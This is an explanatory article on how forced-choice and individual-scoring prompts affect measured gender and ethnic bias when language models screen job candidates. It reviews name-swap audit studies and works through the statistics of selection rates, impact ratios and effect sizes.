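# Forced-choice prompting of language models and the amplification of bias between candidates

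## What is forced-choice prompting, and how is preferential treatment measured?

Forced-choice prompting is a way of getting a decision from a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to reply to written instructions. The instruction, or prompt, presents two or more candidates and requires the model to name one, with no ties allowed. The main alternative is individual scoring, in which the model rates one candidate per prompt and someone compares the ratings afterwards. Some papers call this pointwise or absolute evaluation. Hiring is the usual test case because employers already use language models to sort job applications, but the same formats are also used when one model grades another's answers.

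The choice of format matters because it may affect how a model treats different groups of people. A model could give women's and men's CVs nearly the same scores and still pick one sex noticeably more often when it has to choose between candidates. Testing for this requires careful prompting and even more careful measurement.

### One job, two CVs, three prompts

Suppose a hospital is hiring a payroll officer and has two applicants, Emily Walsh and James Porter. Each has run payroll for six years, Emily at a logistics firm and James at a university. They hold the same certificate and know the same software. Their CVs are matched, meaning that a sensible recruiter would struggle to say which is better. A decision between candidates whose relevant merits are equal or almost equal is a near-tie.

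The hospital could start with individual scoring:

> Here is a job description for a payroll officer and the CV of Emily Walsh. Rate the candidate's fit for the job from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent). Answer with the number only.

The model might reply "8" for Emily's CV and, in a fresh session, "8" again for James's. The hospital still has to set a cut-off (interview everyone with a 7 or more, say) or choose the candidate with the highest score, and it needs a rule for ties, which will be common on a ten-point scale. Lippens (2024), in *Computer says 'no'*, used a prompt of this kind, asking ChatGPT to score from 1 to 100 how likely it would be to invite the candidate to an interview. Lippens then had to test separately how different cut-offs would affect the outcome, because the scores alone don't determine who gets invited.

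Researchers can sometimes get a finer score than the one the model prints by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) did this with a seven-point scale in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, which studied models as graders of other models' writing. On the hospital's scale, a model that puts 70% on an 8 and 30% on a 9 has an average of 8.3 but will usually print 8, so a small preference can show up only in the average.

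The second prompt shows both applicants:

> Here is a job description for a payroll officer and two CVs, one from Emily Walsh and one from James Porter. Which candidate is better for the job? You must choose one. Answer with the name only.

A prompt with exactly two candidates is a pairwise comparison. This one is also a forced choice, but not all pairwise comparisons are. Tripathi and colleagues, for example, let the model answer A, B or C, with C for a tie. Here the reply is a name, "Emily Walsh", and with only two applicants the hospital can act on it immediately. But the reply would be the same whether the model rated Emily far above the other applicant or only slightly above.

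Pairwise comparison is awkward for larger pools. Comparing every pair among 50 applicants takes 1,225 prompts. A knockout tournament takes 49, but the winner may depend on the draw. The results may not even form a ranking, since a model can prefer Emily to James, James to a third applicant, and the third applicant to Emily. Tripathi and colleagues count this intransitivity among the weaknesses of relative judgements.

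So the hospital might put everybody into one prompt:

> Here is a job description for a payroll officer and ten CVs. Name the one candidate we should hire.

The reply is again a single name, which leaves the order of the other nine unknown. To get a shortlist of three, the hospital would have to remove the winner and ask again, or request a ranking of all ten. Pairs and lists, unlike individual scoring, are also subject to position bias. The prompt has to present the candidates in some order, and a model may choose one because of its place in that order.

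### Swapping the names

The method for testing these prompts comes from research on human employers. In a correspondence experiment, researchers answer real job advertisements with applications from people who don't exist. The applications are about equally good but carry names that signal different traits, such as ethnicity or sex, and the researchers count the invitations each group of names receives. One of the classic cases is a 2002 study of résumés in Boston and Chicago, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission cites in its account of race discrimination. Because the researchers decide which name goes on which résumé, a gap in invitations that persists over many applications can't come from differences in education or experience.

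In a field experiment, two identical CVs under different names would reveal the test to the employer, so researchers vary the documents, which adds noise. Lippens points out that using a language model removes this problem. The model keeps no memory between separate prompts sent through the developer's programming interface, so an experimenter can send the same CV repeatedly and change only the name.

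This makes a name swap possible, in which the experimenter presents the same documents again with the group cue exchanged. With individual scoring, the experimenter scores a CV under Emily's name, scores it again under James's name, and takes the difference. A forced choice needs two prompts per pair of CVs, the design used in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026). In the first prompt, the logistics CV carries Emily's name and the university CV carries James's. In the second, the names are swapped and the documents stay in the same order. Together, the two prompts have four possible results.

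| Choice in the first prompt | Choice after the swap | What decided |
|---|---|---|
| Emily (logistics CV) | James (logistics CV) | The document, or its place in the prompt |
| James (university CV) | Emily (university CV) | The document, or its place in the prompt |
| Emily (logistics CV) | Emily (university CV) | The name |
| James (university CV) | James (logistics CV) | The name |

Over the two prompts, a model that chooses based on the content of the CVs picks each name once, and so does a model that always picks the first CV. Apart from chance, then, only the names can move the total away from half.

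Suppose an auditor does this with 100 pairs of CVs, each with one woman's name and one man's, which makes 200 decisions. In 70 pairs the model picks the same document both times. In 25 it picks the woman's name both times, and in 5 the man's. It therefore picks women's names in 70 + 50 = 120 decisions (60%) and men's names in 70 + 10 = 80 (40%). Some of the 30 pairs in which the choice followed the name may be due to chance, since models often give different answers to the same prompt. An even total can also hide choices that follow the name. If those 30 pairs had split 15 and 15, the overall result would have been 50–50.

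Swapping names isolates the effect of the name, but some names suggest an age or social class as well as a sex or ethnicity. Researchers usually address this by using many names for each group, preferably ones already tested on the public. Lippens used sets of names that earlier surveys had validated, including one that took account of socioeconomic status.

### What counts as preferential treatment

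Here, preferential treatment means a difference in outcome caused by a group cue irrelevant to the job, such as a first name, a pronoun or a line reading "Gender: Female". The definition applies whichever group gains, and it does not depend on whether a model can intend anything.

A gap in outcomes between groups is not enough to show preferential treatment. Suppose the payroll job requires a certificate held by 60% of the women who apply and 40% of the men, and the model passes exactly the people who hold it. Women then get through at one and a half times the rate of men, but swapping the names would change no decisions, so there is no preferential treatment. (Whether the certificate is a fair requirement is a separate question, and an important one in discrimination law.) There can also be preferential treatment without a gap, if the groups get through at equal rates only because the names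 on the weaker group's CVs improve their chances. Ordinary hiring records mix the effects of qualifications and names. In a name swap the qualifications are the same by construction, so a gap there can count as evidence of preferential treatment when the same gap in a company's files might not.

### Measuring choices

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of decisions in which a group's members win. In the audit above it was 60% for women and 40% for men. The US *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), in the Code of Federal Regulations, instead define the rate as the proportion of a group's applicants whom the employer hires, promotes or otherwise selects. The two definitions give the same number when every choice is between one woman and one man, but they differ for longer lists. If each of 100 lists has five women and five men, and women win 60 of the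 lists, women take 60% of the decisions, but their selection rate under the Guidelines is 12% (60 out of 500) and men's is 8% (40 out of 500).

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the audit, the odds for women are 60/40, or 1.5. Under a cut-off, where women and men pass or fail separately, the usual measure is an odds ratio, which is one group's odds divided by the other's. If 60% of women and 50% of men clear the bar, the odds are 1.5 and 1.0, and the odds ratio is 1.5. Comparisons between the formats are easy to misread because 1.5 can describe either a 60/40 split in a forced choice or pass rates of 60% and 50% under a cut-off.

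The impact ratio is the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's. In the audit it is 40/60, or 0.67. US enforcement agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, the legal term for a substantially different selection rate that disadvantages a group. The EEOC's official Q&A, *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, gives the example of an employer that hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The rates are 60% and 30%, so the ratio is 0.5, which indicates adverse impact under the rule.

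In a forced choice between one woman and one man, the four-fifths threshold is a selection-rate ratio of 0.8, which means that one is chosen 55.6% of the time and the other 44.4%.

The EEOC calls the rule a rule of thumb, not a legal definition. In one of its examples, an employer hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, but four hires are too few to support a conclusion. In another, a policy of rejecting people with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants nationwide. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is about 0.94, but the agencies would still find adverse impact because the numbers are large and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

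The rule's legal standing has become uncertain. On June 9, 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines containing it are unlawful and unconstitutional. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, then removed them from its own regulations. The EEOC has also proposed rescinding them but had not done so as of early December 2026. Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'*, reports experts' advice that employers should not take this as permission to drop adverse-impact analysis. The ratio remains useful for describing a disparity, whatever happens to the rule.

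### Measuring scores, and comparing the two

Scores need another kind of measure, because a gap of 0.1 points means little until one knows how much the scores vary. Cohen's d, which comes from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

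If CVs under women's names average 8.1, CVs under men's names average 8.0, and the standard deviation of the scores is 0.5, then d is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. In a name swap, every CV has two scores, and some analysts instead divide by the standard deviation of the differences between them. If that standard deviation is 0.2, the same gap of 0.1 points gives a d of 0.5, so it helps to check which version a paper reports.

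For proportions, the counterpart is Cohen's h:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, and the angles are in radians. For 60% and 40%, h is 1.772 − 1.369, or about 0.40. The formula transforms the proportions because a few percentage points matter more near 0% or 100% than in the middle. Going from 5% to 10% gives an h of 0.19, while going from 50% to 55% gives only 0.10. The result also depends on the baseline. Rozado compares the two groups' shares with each other. Comparing the women's 60% with the 50% expected from an impartial model would give 0.20, half as much, for the same decisions.

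Cohen's d and h are on different scales, so a d of 0.1 from individual scoring and an h of 0.4 from a forced choice do not mean that the model's preference has quadrupled. Cohen's d measures the difference between two mean scores in standard deviations, while h is the distance between two transformed proportions and cannot exceed π, about 3.14. Cohen suggested the same rough labels for both measures: 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

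Any amplification that remains once the measurements are in comparable units has two possible sources. The first is selection arithmetic. Choosing the highest score or applying a cut-off turns a fixed gap in scores into a gap in selections, so a candidate who scores 8.1 can be chosen over one who scores 8.0 just as a 10 would be chosen over a 1. The second is the comparison effect, in which the model gives more or less weight to a cue, such as a name, because the candidates appear together in the prompt.

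## Do models favour one group more when they must choose?

In the most direct experiment on this question, language models favoured women by a clear margin when they had to choose. Rozado had 22 models choose between pairs of CVs and also rate the same CVs one at a time, and the ratings hardly differed between the sexes. Other studies differ on which group gains. Tests of newer models have found little or no difference between the two formats, although the most thorough test allowed ties, so the models did not have to choose.

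### Choices and ratings of the same CVs

Rozado used 13 models to write ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions. For each job description, each of 22 models had to choose the more suitable of two candidates with CVs from the right profession, one under a woman's name and one under a man's. Rozado then repeated each pair with the names swapped, for a total of 22 × 700 × 2 = 30,800 decisions. In about 0.4% of them, the model refused to choose or gave a name that matched neither candidate, which left 30,690.

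The models chose the woman in 56.9% of decisions and the man in 43.1%. Cohen's h is 0.28, between small and medium, and the impact ratio is 0.76, a little below the four-fifths threshold. Women could finish nearly 14 percentage points ahead only if the woman was chosen with either CV in at least about 14% of the pairs, so the names affected the choice at least that often.

All 22 models chose women more often, and each model's result stayed statistically significant after a correction for running many tests. Women were also chosen more often in each of the 70 professions, although the difference for carpenters could have been due to chance. The preference was no weaker in larger models or in models that reason at length before answering.

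Further experiments changed what the models could see:

| Information about the candidates | Result | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | Women chosen in 56.9% | 0.28 |
| Names and a line reading "Gender: Female" or "Gender: Male" | Women chosen in 58.9% | 0.36 |
| "Candidate A" for every man, "Candidate B" for every woman | Candidate A chosen in 52.3% | 0.09 |
| Labels A and B shared equally between the sexes | Women and men level | – |
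| Names, with pronouns added for one candidate | Candidate with pronouns chosen in 53.0% | 0.12 |

The neutral labels tested whether the CVs themselves favoured women. When every man was Candidate A, men gained a small advantage because of the label, since 12 of the 22 models significantly preferred A and two preferred B. The gap disappeared once men and women carried each label equally often. So the CVs did not favour women, and the preference in the main experiment depended on the cues to a candidate's sex. Most models also leaned towards whichever CV came first, but the name swap put each sex first equally often.

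The same models rated the same CVs from 1 to 10. CVs under women's names scored slightly higher, with a Cohen's d of 0.09, less than half of what Cohen called small. The difference was statistically significant across all models combined because there were so many ratings, but it was not significant for any single model after correction.

The lack of significant results for single models is hard to reconcile with the pooled result. Rozado reports a pooled t statistic (the average difference divided by its standard error) of 16.14. If the 22 models contributed equally, each would have a t statistic of about 3.4 (16.14/√22), which would normally remain significant after the correction. At least some models should have reached significance, unless the individual tests used fewer observations. The lack of significant results is therefore only weak evidence that single models scored women and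 men equally.

The gap in ratings is not always small. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models scored candidates individually in a Japanese hiring setting, and women's names raised scores by 0.16 points on average. Dividing that by the standard deviation of the differences gives an effect size (d) of 0.22. For GPT-4o, which Rozado also tested, d was 0.38.

The contrast between the choices and the ratings does not show that the bias tripled, because 0.09 is a d and 0.28 is an h. The prompts also differed, since the choice was about who suited a particular job description and the rating was about the professional qualifications in one CV. Rozado's explanation is that biases can go undetected when a model sees one CV and appear when it has to compare two, which would be a comparison effect. But selection arithmetic could produce the same pattern, because a very slight preference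 could decide many choices between matched CVs even if the name counted for no more than it did in the ratings.

Rozado also names two limits on how far the result applies. First, the CVs and job descriptions were synthetic, and real ones vary more in format and style. Women and men may also describe similar work differently, which swapping names can't reproduce. Second, the candidates were closely matched, so the experiment can't show whether the preference would shrink or grow if one of them were clearly better. Employers often end up with a few finalists of similar quality, but at the start of a search the applications usually include many weak ones.

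### Two people for two roles

The idea that comparisons bring out bias is older than this experiment. Bai, Wang and colleagues took it from psychology in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; later version in PNAS, 2025). Psychologists distinguish the views people state from their implicit biases, which are automatic associations they may not endorse. They had found that implicit biases predict behaviour best when people compare two candidates instead of assessing each independently.

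In the relative version of the task, a model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns them to two roles. For example, it describes Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and decides which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. The score is the share of assignments that follow the stereotype, so 0.5 means no bias. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, Bai and colleagues found significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Most of the bias went against the marginalised group, although gay people did better than straight people.

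To see how much the comparison contributed, the researchers gave GPT-4 an absolute version of the task, in which it wrote a profile of one person and answered yes or no to one assignment, such as whether Ben should lead the workshop on home. The figures below are the average shares of yes answers.

| | Favourable role | Unfavourable role |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a marginalised group | 0.97 | 0.85 |
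| Member of the other group | 0.93 | 0.59 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was less likely to make biased decisions when it wasn't comparing candidates, though still not perfectly unbiased. That seems right for favourable roles, where GPT-4 nearly always said yes to both groups, and slightly more often to the marginalised group. But it agreed to give unfavourable roles to members of marginalised groups 26 percentage points more often, which is a large gap for a format that was supposed to show little bias.

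The two versions also differ in more than the number of people shown:

- In the relative task, giving management to Ben leaves weddings for Julia, so one decision settles both roles. In the absolute task, the model can say yes to everybody for everything, and it mostly did.
- The model makes up the profiles, so the stereotype can enter before the decision. In one printed answer, Steve should be chief because he is confident and commanding, and Dianne should be an advocate because she follows instructions. With no fixed documents, there is nothing on which to swap the names.
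- The absolute prompt began with a word-association exercise that named both Ben and Julia. The other person was therefore still in the prompt, even though the final question didn't mention them.

The experiment supports the idea that a model can pass a yes-or-no test and still assign people to roles by stereotype. It can't show how much of the difference came from the model seeing two people together and how much came from having to give them different roles.

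### Which group gains

In Rozado's experiment, the models favoured women in every profession, and chose them more often in professions that employ more women in the United States (a correlation of 0.48). A general preference for women seems to have combined with stereotypes about who does which job.

Other forced-choice tests have produced the opposite result. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave six open models (ones that anyone can download and run) 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government portal. For each advertisement, they asked which of two equally qualified candidates, Mr. X or Ms. X, should get an interview, without providing CVs. They then repeated the question with the two titles in reverse order. The table shows how often each model chose the woman in each order, excluding refusals, and the simple average of the two.

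| Model | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18% |
| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% | 51% |

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi summarise their results as showing that most models tend to favour men, especially for better-paid jobs. But in their figures for the original order, three models favoured men and three favoured women. Ministral looks the most biased against women, but it was responding almost entirely to the order of the titles. Averaging the orders gives three models that favoured women, two that favoured men and one with no clear preference.

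These gaps are far larger than Rozado's, and the lack of CVs is a likely reason. When the prompt describes the candidates as equally qualified and gives only a title for each, the model can base its choice only on the advertisement, the title and the order of the candidates. The advertisement had some influence. Llama 3.1, the most stable of the six models, chose the woman for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs.

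The study has no individual scores for candidates, so it can't show whether choosing between them amplified bias. It found that the favoured group depends on the model and the setting, even among models of similar size given the same prompt.

Results for race vary as well. In the role-assignment task, GPT-4 tended to recommend applicants with Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names for lower-status jobs and those with white names for higher-status ones. But in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that white men had the lowest selection rate across nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, when the models had to choose between reworded copies of the same résumé. The differences were smaller, or reversed, for a sales job that required German, and GPT-5 showed almost none. Rozado leaves the cause open, while Castleman and colleagues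 suggest that training meant to remove bias against minorities may have overcorrected. That would explain why several recent studies find preferences for women and Black candidates, but Castleman and colleagues didn't test it by comparing models before and after such training.

### Newer models, and the option of a tie

The three older studies used models such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which newer models have superseded. A forced choice requires a model both to compare the candidates and to pick one, and more recent work has started to separate the two.

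Castleman and colleagues asked models to compare two candidates but let them abstain when the two were equally qualified. On pairs for software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained 99% of the time, GPT-5 98% and Claude Sonnet 4 95%, while the small Llama 3.1 8B abstained only 18% of the time. When models chose a candidate, they still picked women more often than men and Black candidates more often than white ones. Because the stronger models rarely chose, this preference affected very few of their decisions. If an employer removes the option to abstain, the model must also choose between candidates it would have called equal.

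The same thing can happen with no second candidate. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested decision models, which give a probability for each of a fixed set of answers so that software can act on the most likely one. One task was to guess whether a girl, a boy or a non-binary child had written a phrase that contained no clue to the writer's gender. The model clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 against "boy", but "girl" made up 89% of the top answers that were either "girl" or "boy". When "can't tell" was added as an option, the model chose it for every phrase.

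Few studies have tested newer models in both formats. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash score synthetic profiles of freelance software developers, then rank random groups of three. Female and Arabic names had little effect on the scores but carried more weight in the rankings. This looks like a comparison effect, but it is hard to be sure because each attribute's weight is a share of the total. The shares for experience and platform reputation fell sharply in the rankings, so the names' share could have grown even if their influence did not. The weights also ignore direction, so they don't show which group gained. In addition, the ranking prompt in the paper's appendix is an instruction to score a single profile out of ten, as is the scoring prompt. Hoffmann and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

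A larger study found that the small advantage for Asian names reversed when models had to choose, rather than growing. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to judge requests for help with rent, medical bills and education. When the models rated requests individually on a five-point scale, Asian names scored 0.05 points higher than white names, and Black names scored 0.09 points higher. Women and men scored the same. When the models ranked several requests together, Asian names placed 0.07 positions below white names, and Black names were level with white names. These effects are tiny, and they may not apply to hiring. But the reversal for Asian names is interesting because ranking requests by their individual scores shouldn't produce it. A group with slightly higher scores should also rank slightly higher.

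In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether that reversal carries over to hiring, lending and medical triage. They used five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model saw 12 profiles per field under 40 names, rated them from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the researchers used extra rankings to rule out a penalty for Black names as large as the one Lukk found for Asian names.

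In hiring, women did 0.03 standard deviations better in the ratings than in the rankings, which goes against amplification. The 95% interval runs from −0.14 to +0.20, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

This is the best evidence so far on current models, and it doesn't support the idea that comparing candidates generally increases bias. It doesn't overturn Rozado's result, though, because Vohra and Ravikiran never forced the models to choose between matched candidates, where a slight preference has the most room to matter. They allowed ties, and the models always tied the four applications when only the names differed. The models never tied applications that differed in quality, but quality could determine most of the order in those cases.

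They deliberately left it out because they think forcing a model to order identical applications produces an arbitrary answer in which only position has a systematic effect. Rozado's data are evidence against that view, at least for older models, because names still affected the total when each sex came first equally often. Vohra and Ravikiran themselves accept that part of the reversal may come from forcing an order. No published test appears to have settled the question by having 2026 models both score matched candidates individually and choose between the same candidates with no ties allowed.

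## How does a small gap in scores become a large gap in selections?

How often a slightly favoured group wins depends on the size of its advantage compared with the other differences between the candidates. If the candidates are nearly identical and the model's scores barely vary between runs, a very small advantage can decide almost every choice.

Under simple assumptions, this selection arithmetic accounts for roughly a third to a half of the preference for women that Rozado found in forced choices. The rest could be due to a comparison effect or something else.

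### A bonus and some noise

Suppose a model gives each applicant for the payroll job a score with three parts:

score = merit + bonus + noise

Merit is what the CV is worth. The bonus, b, is what a woman's name adds, so only Emily gets it. Noise is the part of the score that would change if the hospital sent the same prompt again, since language models usually pick their words partly at random. We assume that Emily's noise and James's noise are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation s.

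The two CVs have equal merit, so merit cancels out of the difference:

Emily's score − James's score = b + (Emily's noise − James's noise)

When two independent quantities are subtracted, their variances add up. The variance here is s² + s² = 2s², which makes the standard deviation of the difference s√2. Emily wins whenever the difference is above zero, and the probability of that is

P(Emily wins) = Φ(b / (s√2))

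where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With no bonus, Φ(0) = 0.5 and each candidate wins half the time. The table shows what happens to a bonus of 0.1 points on a ten-point scale as the noise shrinks.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Bonus in standard deviations | Emily wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.1 | 52.8% |
| 0.5 points | 0.2 | 55.6% |
| 0.1 points | 1 | 76.0% |
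| 0.05 points | 2 | 92.1% |
| None | – | 100% |

The name adds 0.1 points to the score in every row. For small gaps, each tenth of a standard deviation adds about 2.8 percentage points to the favoured candidate's share of selections. A bonus of 0.2 standard deviations, which Cohen would have called small, raises that share to 55.6%. In a choice between one woman and one man, this is also the four-fifths threshold, since the other candidate's 44.4% is four-fifths of 55.6%.

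In the last row, the candidate with the bonus would win every time, whether the bonus was 0.001 points or five. When candidates are otherwise identical and there is no noise, a forced choice shows the direction of a preference but not its size.

Recording the probability that the model assigns to each answer can recover some of the information about the size of the gap. *Who can we trust?* (2026), a paper on combining language-model judges, distinguishes between fitting a statistical model to the choices alone and fitting it to these probabilities. If a model assigns 51% to "Emily" and 49% to "James", always taking the likelier answer gives Emily the job every time, even though the probabilities differ by only two percentage points.

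Real CVs usually differ in merit. A model with no noise would always pick the candidate with the higher total of merit and bonus. In a name swap, its choice would follow the name only when the gap in merit between the two CVs was smaller than the bonus. To match Rozado's result, that would have to happen in about 14% of pairs. If merit is normally distributed, the same formula applies, with s now covering the spread in merit as well as the noise.

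The same bonus therefore matters more among finalists of similar quality than among a mixed pile of applications. With the same model and prompt, an employer could see almost no effect in the first round and a clear effect in the last.

### How noisy are real models?

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured the noise by asking two older OpenAI models to judge the same pairs of answers 50 times. The 29 questions covered subjects such as coding, ethics and writing. Each model also scored every answer individually 50 times.

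On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same question. About three in ten questions produced the same verdict all 50 times, while the verdicts on others were split almost evenly. But the average scores of the two answers were only 0.19 points apart on a ten-point scale for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini.

Yagubyan calls this a paradox and concludes that forced choices can amplify weak or nonexistent preferences, although the judges could in fact declare a tie. The result is less puzzling under the formula, where a gap of 0.19 points would produce GPT-4o-mini's average majority of about 87% if the noise in a single score had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. This is only an illustration, because a comparison may also introduce other influences, such as the order of the answers.

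The formula also predicts that more noise weakens a preference. Rozado's data allow a rough check because each choice used a random temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's answers. Models chose women less often at higher temperatures, as predicted, but the correlation (−0.37) was not statistically significant.

### Odds and longer lists

The idea of treating a comparison as a contest between two noisy quantities is about a century old. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), which uses comparisons to rank exam questions, traces it to the law of comparative judgment that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Research on language models more often uses a logistic version, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each candidate a positive strength, α:

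P(i beats j) = αᵢ / (αᵢ + αⱼ)

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) uses this formula to turn comparisons between texts into a scale, such as one for the negativity of political advertisements. The formula is convenient for hiring mainly because the odds of Emily beating James are her strength divided by his. If her strength is 1.32 and his is 1, she wins 1.32/2.32 = 56.9% of the time, which is Rozado's result.

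The logarithm of a candidate's strength behaves like a score, so a bonus can be added to it. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, do this for models that grade other models:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ + λ_A − λ_B)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the θ terms are the two models' abilities, γ is the effect of position, and the λ terms are the judge's affinity for each model. Katoch and colleagues estimated from a GPT-4 judge's data that its affinity for models from its own provider was 0.411. With that affinity, the provider's model would win about 60% of the time against an equally good answer if position had no effect. Odds of 1.32 correspond to a smaller affinity of 0.28.

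*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of evaluators who favour men whenever they compare a man with a woman. The basic Bradley–Terry formula has no term for this bonus, so fitting it to the evaluators' choices would make the men look stronger than they are.

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule that extends the formula to lists. A candidate's chance of winning is their own strength divided by the sum of all the candidates' strengths. If one of ten candidates has a strength of 1.32 and the others each have a strength of 1, the favoured candidate wins 1.32/(1.32 + 9) = 12.8% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten were equal. The other nine each win 9.7% of the time.

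The favoured candidate's lead is smaller in percentage points than it was in a pair, but the ratio of the two candidates' chances is still 0.76 (9.7/12.8), because Luce's rule assumes that the odds between two candidates don't depend on who else is on the list.

If the noise is normally distributed instead, a candidate with a bonus large enough to win 56.9% of pairs would win about 14.3% of ten-candidate lists, and each other candidate's chance would fall to about two-thirds of that. The highest of ten scores usually comes from far up the bell curve, where a small advantage makes more difference. The two formulas give nearly the same results for pairs, so results from pairs alone can't show which one to use for a shortlist.

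### One gap, three cut-offs

When candidates are scored individually, a cut-off can also turn a gap in scores into a gap in selections. Suppose a large pool has equal numbers of women and men. Each group's scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, but women average 0.09 standard deviations higher than men. The employer accepts everyone above a certain score.

| Who gets through | Women | Men | Impact ratio |
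|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 51.8% | 48.2% | 0.93 |
| Top tenth | 10.8% | 9.2% | 0.85 |
| Top hundredth | 1.12% | 0.88% | 0.79 |

To select the top half, the cut-off must be midway between the two averages, 0.045 standard deviations below the women's and 0.045 above the men's. Φ(0.045) = 51.8% of women therefore pass, compared with 48.2% of men. The other rows use the same method with a higher cut-off.

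The ratio falls because the bonus changes the outcome only for women who would otherwise have scored just below the cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces the number of women just below it, but it reduces the number who would have passed without the bonus by a larger proportion. Women who pass only because of the bonus therefore make up a growing share of the women who pass.

With this gap, the ratio drops below 0.8 when the employer takes slightly less than the top 2%. An employer using these scores would pass the four-fifths test if it interviewed one applicant in ten, but fail if it interviewed one in a hundred.

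Official audits may use a cut-off that no employer applies. New York City's rules on automated hiring tools, which American Legal Publishing hosts, require an audit of a scoring tool to report a "scoring rate" for each group. AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* defines this as the share of a group's members who score above the median of the whole sample. This corresponds to the top-half row of the table, so the audit would report 0.93 for this tool even if its users interviewed only the top 1%.

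With the same gap, women would win 52.5% of forced-choice pairs, a ratio of 0.90. Rozado's ratio of 0.76 is lower than any in the table. A cut-off would have to select only about the top 0.3% to produce a ratio that low from a gap of 0.09. So the forced choices produced a larger disparity than most realistic cut-offs would, but a very selective employer could get a similar disparity from individual scores.

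### Rounding and ties

The examples so far assume that scores can take any value, but models often print whole numbers.

Suppose the underlying scores average about 8, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and women have the same advantage of 0.09 standard deviations, or 0.045 points. The model rounds each score to the nearest whole number. If the employer compares a random woman with a random man, the woman has the higher rounded score 26.1% of the time, the man has it 22.4% of the time, and they tie 51.5% of the time. The outcome of just over half the comparisons therefore depends on how the employer handles ties.

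| How ties are settled | Women win | Men win |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Always for the woman | 77.6% | 22.4% |
| Always for the man | 26.1% | 73.9% |

Settling ties with a coin toss slightly reduces the original advantage, which would have given women 52.5% without rounding. Few employers would openly settle every tie in favour of one sex, but a rule that looks neutral can still favour one. For example, if ties go to whoever applied first, men gain when they tend to apply sooner.

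Rounding hides more of the preference when the scores vary less. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points instead of 0.5, about 97.5% of comparisons would be ties. An auditor who saw only the printed scores would find that women and men received an 8 almost every time, and could easily miss the preference.

A forced choice makes the model break ties. Castleman and colleagues note that many systems prohibit abstention so that they can produce a definite list of top candidates. Anything that gives one candidate a slight edge can then decide the choice, including factors unrelated to the candidate's group.

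In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested nine open models on 620 résumés that differed only in a final section about community work, activities and interests. Some versions included hints that the candidate was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random word choice added no noise to the results.

When the models scored résumés individually, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. In forced choices, minority candidates were selected at 0.39 times the rate of the Anglo comparator, far below the four-fifths threshold. This gap disappeared when the models could declare a tie.

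Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious. The models overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate came first, and they tended to pick a résumé with the extra section over one without it, even when the section contained no ethnic cue. The ratio therefore can't be used to estimate how strongly the models favour Anglo candidates. It does show how unequal forced choices can be when the candidates' scores are nearly equal and little else decides the outcome.

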